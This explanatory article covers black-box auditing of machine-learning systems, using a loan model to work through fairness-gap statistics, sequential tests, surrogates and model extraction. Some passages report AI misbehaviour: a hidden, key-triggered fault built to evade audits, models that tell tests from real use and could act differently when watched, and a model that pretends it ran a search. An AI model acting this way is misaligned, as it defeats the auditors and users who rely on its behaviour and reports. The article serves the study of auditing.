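# Auditing machine-learning systems from the outside, using stored outputs, queries and surrogate models

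## What an outside auditor can see, and what a surrogate is

An audit of a machine-learning system systematically checks it against a claim, rule or expectation, for example that a hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates, or that a flight-search site lists the cheapest fare first. Staff at the company that built the system can read its code, training data and weights (the numbers that are set in training and determine how the system behaves), but most other people cannot. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes who typically has which kind of access. Internal teams have white-box access, meaning that they can inspect the weights and internal activity or compute with them. Regulators and trusted third-party auditors often get only part of that access. Outside researchers, civil-society groups and users have black-box access,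 meaning that they see outputs but not weights, code or internal activity.

Outputs are better evidence than this ranking might suggest, because they come from the model now in use. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the same training data, and even the same training procedure, can lead to many different models, so an auditor who reads only those learns little for certain about the one in use. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, describes looking for patterns in pairs of inputs and outputs as one of the most typical ways to audit a model. Whether this is enough is disputed, and Cen and Alur call it a minimum.

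### A lender with 10,000 applicants

Suppose that a lender puts every loan application through a model. This is the audited system, *f* in formulas. Last year 10,000 people applied, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The lender approved 5,400 people in group A, which is 60%, and 450 in group B, which is 45%. The difference of 15 percentage points is the parity gap. If *f*(*x*) is 1 when the model approves applicant *x* and 0 when it refuses, then

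parity gap = | average of *f*(*x*) over group A − average of *f*(*x*) over group B |

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses the same definition, averaging over the distribution of inputs in each group. The gap therefore depends on the applicants as well as the model, and it may shrink if richer people apply next year, even if the model doesn't change. The audit pool is the set of inputs over which the auditor wants the answer, here the 10,000 applicants.

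Some rules use the ratio between groups' rates instead of the difference used in this definition. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines an impact ratio as one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For the lender, the ratio is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. Pairs of rates with the same difference can have different ratios. Approval rates of 95% and 80% are also 15 percentage points apart, but their ratio is 0.84, and for rates of 20% and 5% it is 0.25.

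### Last year's decisions

The lender's 10,000 decisions are stored outputs, which are records of what the system has already produced on inputs the auditor did not choose. If the file gives each applicant's group and the decision, the auditor can compute last year's gap exactly by counting. The records cover the real applicants in their real proportions, so the auditor doesn't have to guess whether the cases are realistic. The New York rule requires records of this kind, which it calls historical data. It permits test data, meaning any other data, only when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit.

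However, some fields are missing, and they are often the ones that matter. In one of the New York rule's own worked examples, the calculation leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown, roughly 9% of those the tool assessed. Cen and Alur note that an auditor under this rule may not infer the missing values. Leaving people out can change the result considerably. Suppose 200 of the lender's 1,000 applicants in group B left the group question blank. If 150 of those 200 got loans, the remaining 800 include 300 approvals, a rate of 37.5%, and the gap appears to be 22.5 points. If only 30 of them did, the rate is 52.5% and the gap appears to be 7.5 points. The auditor cannot tell from the usable records whether the missing answers have widened or narrowed the apparent gap.

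US mortgage records are a large real example of what an outside auditor can see. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), US lenders report their applications and decisions, and the FFIEC (2026), the council of federal bank regulators, has published the 2025 records of 4,782 institutions. These records leave out a good deal of detail to protect privacy. The CFPB's *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019), a policy of the US consumer finance regulator, withholds the credit score the lender relied on and the result from the lender's automated underwriting system. It replaces the loan amount with the midpoint of a $10,000 band, puts most ages into ten-year bands, and gives the exact debt-to-income ratio only when it is between 36% and 50%. Two applicants who look identical in the public file may therefore have looked quite different to the lender. The file also lacks the output needed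 to audit the underwriting software, because it records the lender's decision and not the software's recommendation.

Even a complete file may not show which input a model relies on, and more data of the same kind will not help. If everyone in group B lives in one postcode and everyone in group A lives elsewhere, a model that marks people down for living in that postcode will leave the same records as one that marks them down for being in group B. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this sort. If two candidate models differ only on combinations of inputs that never occur in the data, no method that learns from the data alone can guarantee a correct prediction of what happens when somebody creates such a combination, however many records it has.

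### Asking the system

An auditor can create such a combination by sending a query, an input chosen to see the output. The auditor takes a refused applicant from group B, changes only the postcode and submits the application again. If the refusal turns into an approval, the model uses the postcode, at least for this applicant. Such tests often start from stored records. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of language models as mortgage underwriters, turns 42,436 real HMDA applications from five states into prompts and varies the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood while holding the financial fields constant.

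Another advantage of queries is that each can depend on earlier answers. Khanzadeh and colleagues use this in a procedure that keeps a list of candidate models consistent with every answer so far. The procedure finds an input on which two candidates differ, sends it to the real system, and removes the candidates that the reply contradicts. It stops when no permitted input can distinguish the remaining candidates. They tested it on networks that read handwritten digits, using images in which the hue of the ink varied with the size of the digit. Networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit to break the link with hue, the networks' outputs differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to identify what a network was responding to. Its guarantee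 holds only if the initial list includes the correct model, which an auditor of a commercial system can rarely know.

Queries give the auditor control over the inputs, but those inputs may be unrealistic. Suppose the auditor invents 500 applications, half from each group, with incomes spread evenly from low to high. The gap in the replies will be the gap for those 500 invented people. To estimate the lender's own gap, the auditor must draw the queries from the audit pool or weight them to match it. Records and queries can also cover different versions of the model. Last year's file reflects last year's model, perhaps with a loan officer occasionally overruling it, while a query tests the model running today and can also test one that the lender has not yet launched. Cen and Alur observe that the New York rule leaves open whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process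 around it. An auditor can settle that question without intending to by choosing records or queries.

### What comes back

The simplest reply is a decision to approve or refuse. The New York rule also lists scores, tags, recommendations and rankings among the outputs that a hiring tool may give. A score gives an auditor more information than a decision. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose predicted probability of repayment is at least 0.5, and changing an applicant's postcode lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.70. The effect is large, but the applicant is still approved, so an auditor who sees only decisions would miss it. To detect the effect of postcode, that auditor would have to find applicants close to the cut-off.

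Many risk models add up their factors in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*) for a predicted probability *p*. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.7 has about 0.85 and 0.9 about 2.2. A factor that the model simply adds shifts every applicant's log-odds by the same amount, but the shift in probability is large in the middle of the range and small near 0 and 1. Goyal and colleagues rank access to the raw score one level above access to the prediction alone, and access to the model's hidden layers higher still.

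For a language model, the lowest level of access is the text of the reply, and the next is the probability that the model gives to each possible word. With text alone, somebody must classify the replies before the auditor can count anything, for example by deciding whether "we would encourage you to reapply" is a refusal. Word probabilities, like a classifier's scores, can distinguish a model that answers "refuse" with probability 0.51 from one that answers it with probability 0.99, though the two may well produce the same text.

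### Four different questions

The parity gap measures average behaviour, and Goyal and colleagues note that an auditor cannot determine it from a single reply. The auditor needs many replies, and how many depends mostly on the smaller group.

A refused applicant instead wants to know what the model did with her application and what would have changed the answer. One query shows the decision, and submitting a few altered copies of her form partly shows which changes would have reversed it. The average is a poor guide to her case, because neither the 15-point gap nor a gap of zero would show whether her group counted against her.

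An auditor may also want to know which inputs the system uses. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) gives the example of SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system, which favoured the airline's own flights by putting competitors' flights on the second screen. To detect this from the rankings, an auditor has to separate the effect of the airline's name from the effects of price, duration, departure time and number of stops, which all vary with it. Changing one input at a time can help, but it may miss an input that the model uses only in combination with others. The lender's model, for example, might ignore the postcode only for applicants with a high income, so changing the postcode for ten applicants and seeing no effect does not prove that the model never uses it.

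Finally, an auditor may ask whether the system ever does some particular thing. If a flight-search site claims to sort by price, a single pricier flight listed above a cheaper one disproves the claim. Failing to find such a pair proves much less. Le Merrer and colleagues give the example of image classifiers, where each input consists of 3 × 224 × 224 numbers and audits are limited to a few hundred queries. Unless the auditor tests every possible input, finding no violations supports only a statistical claim about how rare they are. A fault that appears in one application in 50,000 could leave the lender's parity gap unchanged and be absent from last year's file.

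### A copy to study

Queries cost money, providers limit them, and a list of replies is hard to read. So auditors often fit their own model to the inputs and outputs they have, and study that instead. This model is called a surrogate and written *g* in formulas; some papers call it a mimic or a student model. Le Merrer and colleagues use the name "Bobby", after the police constable, for audits that check outputs against a fixed rule, and "Sherlock" for audits that build a surrogate and then analyse it. In one of their examples, researchers collected Uber's prices through several smartphones and fitted three linear regressions to predict the surge multiplier for the next five minutes.

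A surrogate doesn't need the same internal structure as the original. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) describes a language model auditing risk models for stroke patients, some of them neural networks, through a tool that returned only predictions. Each surrogate had to be a sum of simple terms: a constant, terms proportional to one input, products of two inputs, and hinge terms of the form *β* · max(*x* − *k*, 0). A hinge on age with *k* = 75 adds nothing for patients up to 75 and *β* for every year after that. Anyone can see from such a formula how it uses age. Other surrogates approximate the system only for inputs close to one case. LIME, a widely used method, generates variations of a single input, collects the system's outputs for them, and fits a linear model with few terms. This suits the refused applicant's question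 but gives little information about anybody else.

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the system's on a stated set of inputs. For decisions it can be the share of applicants on whom *f* and *g* agree. Liu and Yang, who had log-odds to compare, report the average absolute difference between the two and also R², which is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between *f* and *g*) / (sum of squared differences between *f* and its own mean)

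so that a perfect copy scores 1 and a surrogate that always answers with the mean scores 0. They compute both on patients from a later period than those who served to train the audited models. What happened to these patients does not enter into it. A perfect copy of a bad model has perfect fidelity. Nor does high fidelity ensure a correct answer to the auditor's own question: in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) a surrogate's agreement with the system rose steadily, but it reproduced the disparity between groups reliably only after some 500 to 750 queries.

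The lender's auditor doesn't need a surrogate to find last year's parity gap, because she can compute it from the complete file. But suppose the lender replaced its model in January and allows 500 queries. The auditor can send up to 500 of the old applications to the new model, fit *g* to the replies, run *g* on all 10,000, and compute the gap as if *g* were the lender's model. This gives a plug-in estimate. She can also query *g* about the postcode as often as she likes. At first, her findings apply only to *g*. Discussing what a court would make of such evidence, Le Merrer and colleagues write, "Every statement made on the surrogate is an assumption." The auditor can check a finding with a few queries to the lender's model, which is a good reason not to use all 500 for fitting *g*.

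A surrogate is easy to confuse with a provider's explanation because the two can have the same form. A lender could run LIME on its own model and send the result to the applicant. HMDA records contain a simpler kind of explanation, the reasons lenders give for their refusals. The provider knows its system and may be telling the truth, but it also has an interest in the answer, and Le Merrer and colleagues warn of "fairwashed" explanations, faked to justify a discriminatory decision. An auditor who uses a surrogate knows which data went in and can measure the fidelity herself, but she has to test a provider's explanation against the system's behaviour. If a refusal letter gives the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as the reason, the auditor can resubmit the application with that ratio lowered step by step, and if the system refuses it at every value, the letter was at best incomplete.

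## What queries alone can establish

The lender's auditor can learn a lot about the new model without fitting a surrogate. She draws past applicants at random from the audit pool, submits them to the model and compares the approval rates. She can calculate the possible error in advance, since it depends mainly on how many applicants she submits.

### How many queries an average takes

Suppose she submits *n* applicants from each group, and the model approves a share *a* of group A and a share *b* of group B. Each decision is a 1 or a 0, so a group's approval rate in the sample has a variance of *a*(1 − *a*)/*n* or *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*. The variances of two independent samples add up, and about 95% of the time the estimated gap is within 1.96 standard deviations of the true one. This gives

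margin of error = 1.96 × √( (*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)) / *n* )

If the new model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, as the old one did, the two products add up to 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.4875. A margin of 5 percentage points then requires 1.96² × 0.4875 / 0.05², or about 750 applicants per group. The products can't add up to more than 0.5, so an auditor who doesn't know the rates can plan for 770. The lender's limit of 500 queries, split evenly, leaves a margin of almost 9 points, so if the measured gap is 15 points, the true gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 24.

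If the auditor drew applicants without regard to group instead of splitting them evenly, only a tenth would come from group B, and she would need about 4,200 queries instead of 1,500 for the same 5-point margin.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many queries, so checking compliance with a legal limit can take a lot of them. Suppose a regulator tolerates a gap of up to 10 points and the true gap is 11. To distinguish the two, the auditor needs a margin of 1 point, which takes roughly 19,000 queries per group, 25 times as many as a margin of 5 points. Even then, the estimate will fall below 11 about half the time, and the margin around it will include 10. For an 80% chance of showing the violation, the auditor needs about 38,000 queries per group.

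The lender had only 1,000 applicants in group B, so these larger numbers make sense only for a claim about applicants in general. If the claim is about last year's 10,000 and the lender lifts its limit, she can submit them all and count. The formula overstates the error whenever the sample is a large share of a finite pool.

### Stopping early

A fixed sample wastes queries when the gap is far from the limit. A gap of 40 points, for example, would be obvious after a few dozen applicants. But ordinary tests aren't valid if the auditor checks the result after every reply and stops once it is statistically significant. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that an auditor who keeps recomputing an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

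Sequential tests set their stopping rules with repeated checks in mind. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, apply one to the parity gap. With a tolerance τ, their hypotheses are

H₀: |*a* − *b*| ≤ τ (the model complies)

H₁: |*a* − *b*| > τ (the model violates the limit)

After each reply the test compares how well the two hypotheses can explain the replies so far:

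Λ = ln( highest likelihood of the replies if |*a* − *b*| > τ / highest likelihood if |*a* − *b*| ≤ τ )

Suppose the tolerance is a 5-point gap in approval rates, and the lender's model has approved 180 of 300 applicants from group A and 135 of 300 from group B. For approval rates *a* and *b*, the likelihood of these replies is *a*^180 (1 − *a*)^120 × *b*^135 (1 − *b*)^165. It is highest at the observed rates, 0.60 and 0.45, which exceed the tolerance. The best-fitting rates within the tolerance are about 0.55 and 0.50, and they make the replies about 20 times less likely, so Λ is about 3.0. The test reports a violation when Λ reaches 2.77, reports compliance when it falls to −1.56, and otherwise continues with another query. Here it stops and reports a violation. With the same rates after only 200 applicants per group, Λ would be about 2.0 and the test would continue.

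Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried this on neural networks that use US census data to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000. They compared men with women, using a tolerance of 5 points and a budget of 4,000 queries. They measured the parity gap and the equal-opportunity gap, which compares approval rates only among people who actually earn that much. The table gives average query counts over 20 runs for the larger of their two standard networks. The smaller one behaved similarly.

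| Data | Gap measured | True gap (points) | Decisions only | Scores | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California census survey | Parity | 9.2 | 2,349 (violation) | 2,157 (violation) | 708 (violation) |
| Adult census data | Parity | 17.2 | 191 (violation) | 94 (violation) | 77 (violation) |
| California census survey | Equal opportunity | 2.0 | 2,711 (compliant) | 1,060 (compliant) | 3,329 (inconclusive) |
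| Adult census data | Equal opportunity | 7.5 | 2,751 (inconclusive) | 2,757 (inconclusive) | 2,512 (inconclusive) |

Scores halved the number of queries needed to find the large parity gap but hardly reduced the number needed to find the smaller one, which log-odds cut by more than two thirds. For equal opportunity, scores sped up one finding of compliance, while log-odds usually prevented the audit from reaching a verdict on the same model. Neither helped much when the gap was 7.5 points.

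These comparisons are indirect because the tests on scores and log-odds measure a different gap, between the groups' averages, with a separate tolerance. A model could give every man a score of 0.6, half the women 0.9 and the other half 0.3. The average scores would be equal, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the model would approve all the men and half the women.

Stopping early also makes a test less likely to reach the correct verdict. In the first row of the table, the decision-only test reached the correct verdict in 75% of runs and no verdict in the rest, while a fixed sample of 4,000 was right every time. In the last row, the sequential test was right in only 20% of runs. The fixed sample was right in all of them, but it was the entire pool of 3,362 people, so it could hardly have been wrong.

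### A test with a guarantee

Pitsiorlas and colleagues derive their thresholds from nominal error rates of 5% for false alarms and 20% for missed violations, but they do not claim that the test achieves those rates. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, give a test that does guarantee its rate of false alarms. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model favours group A. Each round takes one applicant from each group and updates her wealth:

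new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B))

The auditor chooses the stake λ before seeing the replies. If the approval rates are equal, her wealth stays at 1 on average whatever she stakes, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. She can therefore check her wealth after every round, then stop and report a gap as soon as it reaches 20.

With the lender's rates, the model approves only the applicant from A in 33% of pairs and only the one from B in 18%. At a stake of 0.3, the wealth takes about 135 pairs on average to reach 20. To test for a gap above 10 points, Chugg and colleagues subtract 0.1 from the difference in decisions, run a separate game for each direction and raise the target to 40. This takes about 1,450 pairs, even with the best stake. Their bound on the expected number of rounds grows roughly as 1/(gap − tolerance)², so a sequential test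 still needs many rounds when the gap is close to the tolerance.

Experiments on credit, census and insurance data compared the method with an ordinary test repeated on each new batch of records. Without a correction for the repeats, the ordinary test was occasionally faster, but only at settings where it flagged fair models more than half the time.

Checking more groups raises the target further. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) analyses audits that follow several streams of outputs at once, for example one for each age band. The standard correction for ten streams raises the target from 20 to 200. Because wealth grows exponentially when there is something to find, this lengthens the wait by only about three quarters. If the model fails on many streams together, the auditor can multiply the wealths and finish in far fewer rounds. But each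 round uses an output from every stream, so she saves more time than queries.

### Searching for a group that the model fails

All these tests require the auditor to name the groups beforehand. The lender's model might treat groups A and B alike and still misjudge self-employed people in small towns. Zhou and colleagues test the hypothesis that the system meets a set standard in every subgroup above a minimum size, which was 5% of inputs in their experiments. The auditor chooses each case after seeing the earlier results and bets against whichever subgroup looks weakest.

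One audit examined a language-model pipeline that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in the worst of 28 categories. An automated auditor that was not given the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

Passing such an audit proves less than failing it. In simulations, auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance often missed a flaw planted in chemistry questions, and the system passed. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies the whole system only if the search is guaranteed to eventually find a failing subgroup if one exists, and even then only in the limit of a large query budget.

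### Rare behaviour

Many faults affect far fewer than 5% of inputs. If a behaviour occurs on a share ε of inputs, *m* random queries will all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^*m*. This probability falls to 0.05, giving a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, after about 3/ε queries, because ln 20 is about 3. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 inputs, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives 2,996 queries for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance. A fault that affects one loan application in 50,000 needs about 150,000 queries for a 95% chance, and a random set of 10,000 applications has an 18% chance of including a case.

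Medical researchers use the same calculation in reverse. If none of *n* patients in a trial suffers a side effect, the 95% upper limit on its probability is 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence of harm from treatments, recommends this rule for samples above 30. If the lender's auditor sends 500 random applications and finds no faults, a fault could still affect up to 0.6% of applications, or 60 of last year's 10,000.

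Auditing language models takes even more queries, because the same prompt can produce a different reply each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some prompts a harmful reply appears only after 10,000 or more samples. Sampling each of the 313 prompts in its test set that often would take over three million replies. A surrogate can help steer sampling towards rare behaviour. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to define the space of prompts to search.

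### When the test inputs differ from those in use

The figure of 3/ε queries assumes that the auditor draws her queries from the same mix of inputs that the system will meet in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that met snow only rarely in testing and then goes to an owner in a snowy region. To find out how wrong an audit can be in such a case, Srivastava compares a safe system with an unsafe one that gives identical outputs except on a special set of inputs. The symbols are:

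- *m*, the number of test queries, drawn at random from the test inputs
- ε, the share of test inputs that belong to the special set
- δ, the share of inputs in real use that belong to it
- *L*, the difference in average loss between inputs inside and outside the set, where the loss on each input lies between 0 (no harm) and 1

The auditor wants to estimate the average loss in use, which is δ*L* higher for the unsafe system. However she turns the replies into an estimate, her expected error on at least one of the two systems is at least

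(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*

With probability (1 − ε)^*m*, none of the auditor's queries falls in the special set, and she can't tell from the replies which system she has. Her estimate then has at least a 1/2 chance of being on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two possible losses, where it is off by at least δ*L*/2. Her expected error in this case is therefore at least δ*L*/4.

Suppose the lender's model wrongly refuses all seasonal workers. They made up one in 1,000 of last year's applicants, but the lender has just opened a branch in a fishing town, where they make up half of applicants. The auditor sends the model 100 of last year's applications. With ε = 0.001, δ = 0.5, *L* = 1 and *m* = 100, the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. That is a large error when the true share of wrongly refused applicants is either 0 or 0.5. After 3,000 queries the bound falls to 0.006, because she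 would almost certainly have submitted a seasonal worker by then. If seasonal workers had remained at one in 1,000, the bound for 100 queries would be only about 0.0002, so nearly all of the 0.11 comes from the change in the mix of applicants.

If the auditor knows how the mix has changed and has sampled at least some seasonal workers, she can correct for the change by weighting. Chugg and colleagues weight each reply by how common that kind of input is in the population compared with the sample. Here each seasonal worker would get a weight of 500. Their bound on the number of rounds grows with the square of the largest weight, so she would do much better to submit more seasonal workers.

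### Choosing queries adaptively

An auditor who can choose each query in the light of earlier replies might hope to find the special set sooner. Srivastava proves that in the worst case she can't. If the set follows no pattern, every new query has the same chance ε of hitting it, however cleverly she chooses, and *m* queries find it with probability at most *m*ε. The resulting lower bound on her error is

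(ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε)

With the same numbers as before, this bound is about 0.0002, roughly 500 times smaller than the bound for random test queries, and it falls to zero at 1,000 queries. It is so much weaker because it contains ε where the other bound contains δ. Inputs scattered without any pattern will on average be as rare in use as in testing, so they add little to the average loss.

They would matter much more if somebody could deliberately send the system inputs from the set. Srivastava's cryptographic result covers this case. It assumes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key, which cryptographers rely on but nobody has proved. It also assumes that whoever supplies the inputs in use holds the key, and that the auditor has limited computing power, sees only inputs and outputs, and cannot compute the function herself. Under these conditions,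 every input in use can set off the unsafe behaviour, while the auditor's chance of telling the two systems apart stays barely above 50%. If she can compute the function, the result fails. The result applies to deliberate concealment, as in a manipulated audit, not to accidental faults.

Srivastava says that these bounds concern worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The proofs rely on a fault that doesn't affect the model's outputs outside the special set. A model that misjudges seasonal workers will probably also give odd scores to other people with irregular incomes. An auditor who notices this can write 50 applications from seasonal workers and submit them. Srivastava's larger bound doesn't apply to this auditor, because it covers only auditors who draw at random from the test inputs.

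### How large the mismatch is in practice

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For the latest model, GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, although they did better where rates changed by half or more.

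The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product, and estimate that a perfect copy of the live set-up would have kept every error within a factor of about 2.5. An auditor with the right inputs can therefore still get a misleading answer if the tools around the model behave differently from those in the live product.

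Outsiders can't use OpenAI's logs, but Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still surprisingly low for such old data.

Hand-written tests look noticeably different from real use. In a study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. A model that can tell the two apart could behave differently in each, which is the situation in Srivastava's theorem. Testing with realistic conversations reduces this risk but is unlikely to reveal the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

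## What a surrogate adds, and the errors it brings

From a random sample of queries, the lender's auditor learns how often the new model approves people in each group, but not what it would do with a particular applicant she didn't submit. A surrogate gives a prediction for every applicant in the audit pool without further queries. It can also be simple enough to read, like the example in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) of a decision tree of depth three, which reaches each answer after at most three tests of the input. Inputs where the surrogate's predictions are uncertain are good choices for the auditor's next queries.

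How much a surrogate adds depends on what the auditor can assume about the lender's model. Replies about some applicants are evidence about others only if the model applies the same rule to all of them. The simpler she knows that rule to be, the fewer replies she needs.

### Recovering a model exactly

Suppose she knows that the lender uses logistic regression, a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results in log-odds. With *d* inputs,

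log-odds of repayment = *β* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d *x*_d

The unknowns are the constant *β* and the *d* weights. If the lender returns exact probabilities, each query gives one linear equation in these *d* + 1 unknowns. So *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for them, as long as no equation follows from the others. With only two inputs, income and debt-to-income ratio, she needs three applications:

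| Income | Debt ratio | Probability returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 30% | 0.450 | −0.2 |
| $50,000 | 30% | 0.574 | 0.3 |
| $40,000 | 40% | 0.354 | −0.6 |

The first two applications differ only by $10,000 of income, so that amount adds 0.5 to the log-odds. Comparing the first and third shows that 10 points of debt ratio subtract 0.4. Substituting both weights into the first row gives a constant of −1. If she also knows the cut-off, she can use these three queries to compute the decision for all 10,000 applicants, and so the exact parity gap.

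Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method to show that customers could copy a model that a company charges them to query. The logistic regressions they tried took 113 queries at most. More complex models and less detailed replies raise the cost steeply:

| Audited model | Reply | Average queries | Agreement on tested inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
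| Logistic regression | Probability | 41 | 100% |
| Logistic regression | Decision only | 827 | over 99% |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | Probabilities | 5,410 | over 99.9% |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | Decision only | 108,200 | 99.2% |

Rounding the probabilities reduces a copy's accuracy less than withholding them. For logistic models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the copies. Copies made from probabilities rounded to two places were still far more accurate than those made from decisions alone.

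A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so it doesn't give equations to solve. But each end point often has its own confidence value, which Tramèr and colleagues used to identify it. They varied one input until the value changed, found the exact threshold by repeatedly halving the search range, and moved on to the next end point. They needed 1,722 queries for a credit-scoring tree with 26 end points, or 1,150 when the service also accepted inputs with blank fields.

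For all of this, the auditor has to know or guess the type of model. Tramèr and colleagues suggest fitting several types to the same replies and testing each on replies that were held back. Every type may fit poorly, and a lender's system may combine several models with hand-written rules.

### When replies reveal nothing about other applicants

At the other extreme, she assumes nothing, so her candidate models include every possible way of approving and refusing the applicants. She queries 500 of the 1,000 people in group B and sees 225 approvals. One candidate with perfect fidelity on those 500 people approves everyone else in the group, which gives the group an approval rate of 72.5%. Another with the same fidelity refuses everyone else, which gives a rate of 22.5%.

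If the auditor drew the 500 cases at random, she can estimate the rate at 45%, give or take 3 points, but that estimate comes from the random draw, and a surrogate adds nothing to it. Large neural networks used as surrogates can fit almost any set of replies, so their predictions on other inputs depend heavily on how the auditor trained them.

### Querying only for the gap

Between these extremes, the auditor can often find the gap without fully identifying the model. Suppose she knows that the lender approves everyone above some income, but not where the cut-off is. She ranks the 10,000 applicants by income and submits the one in the middle, and the reply determines the decisions for half of them. If she repeats this with the applicants still in doubt, 14 queries determine every decision. After seven, only about 80 applicants are still in doubt. If no more than 20 of them belong to group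 B, the gaps under the remaining cut-offs differ by at most 2 points, so she can stop there and report the midpoint of that range, which is at most 1 point off.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, turn this into a general method. The auditor keeps the set *V* of all candidate models that match every reply so far, and works out the largest and smallest gap among them. To get within ε of the true gap, she needs to bring these two within 2ε of each other. The number of queries this takes in the worst case is

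Cost(*V*) = 0, if the gaps in *V* differ by at most 2ε

Cost(*V*) = 1 + min over *x* of max over *y* of Cost(models in *V* with *f*(*x*) = *y*), otherwise

In words, she picks the input *x* whose least helpful reply *y* leaves the least work. Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic method can do better in the worst case. They also prove that even approximating the work needed in the worst case is computationally infeasible, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

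Their practical version starts from a guess *g* that fits the replies so far. The auditor builds up a small set of test applications. At each step she finds the candidates with the largest and smallest gaps among those that match *g* on this set. If these gaps are more than 2ε apart, she adds applications on which at least one of the two candidates differs from *g*. Once the gaps are within 2ε of each other, she sends the set to the lender. If every reply matches *g*, all the models that could have produced those replies have nearly the same gap, and the audit is over. If any reply doesn't match, *g* was wrong and she makes a new guess.

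The answer also holds for any other candidate model that would give the same replies, so the lender cannot pass the audit and then switch to one that has a very different gap. Auditing with a random sample does not prevent such a switch.

Whether the method saves queries depends on how simple the candidates are. For linear rules with *d* inputs, and groups whose inputs follow normal distributions, Yan and Zhang show that the number of queries needed is roughly the smaller of *d* and 1/ε², where ε is the target error. With 20 inputs and a target error of 1 point, that is about 20 queries instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. But if the candidates can label a large number of inputs in every possible way, in some cases no method does much better than random sampling.

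They tested the practical version with 20 to 120 queries on student records and on data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. At every number of queries, it left a narrower range of possible gaps than random sampling or ordinary active learning, which tries to learn the whole model. Its estimate sometimes had the lowest average error, but sometimes active learning's did. The audited models were logistic regressions, so the assumption of a linear rule was already true.

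Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, go further and never fit the model. Each of their queries contains one applicant from each group, and the reply gives only the differences between the decisions. The auditor learns a surrogate for these differences. After 1,000 queries, the surrogate's error was generally well below that of direct sampling or of reconstructing the model, though reconstruction had almost no error when it found the right model on its list of candidates. The lender also benefits because the auditor doesn't end up with a copy of its product.

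### A faithful copy with the wrong gap

Most auditors can't list the candidates like this. They fit one surrogate, check its fidelity and use its approval gap as their estimate. Suppose the lender's new model approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B, the same rates as last year. The surrogate *g* matches the model on all 10,000 applicants except 150 people in group B, whom the model refuses and *g* approves. Its fidelity is 98.5%. But *g* approves 600 of the 1,000 people in group B, or 60%, the same rate as in group A. The plug-in estimate of the gap is therefore zero, when the true gap is 15 points.

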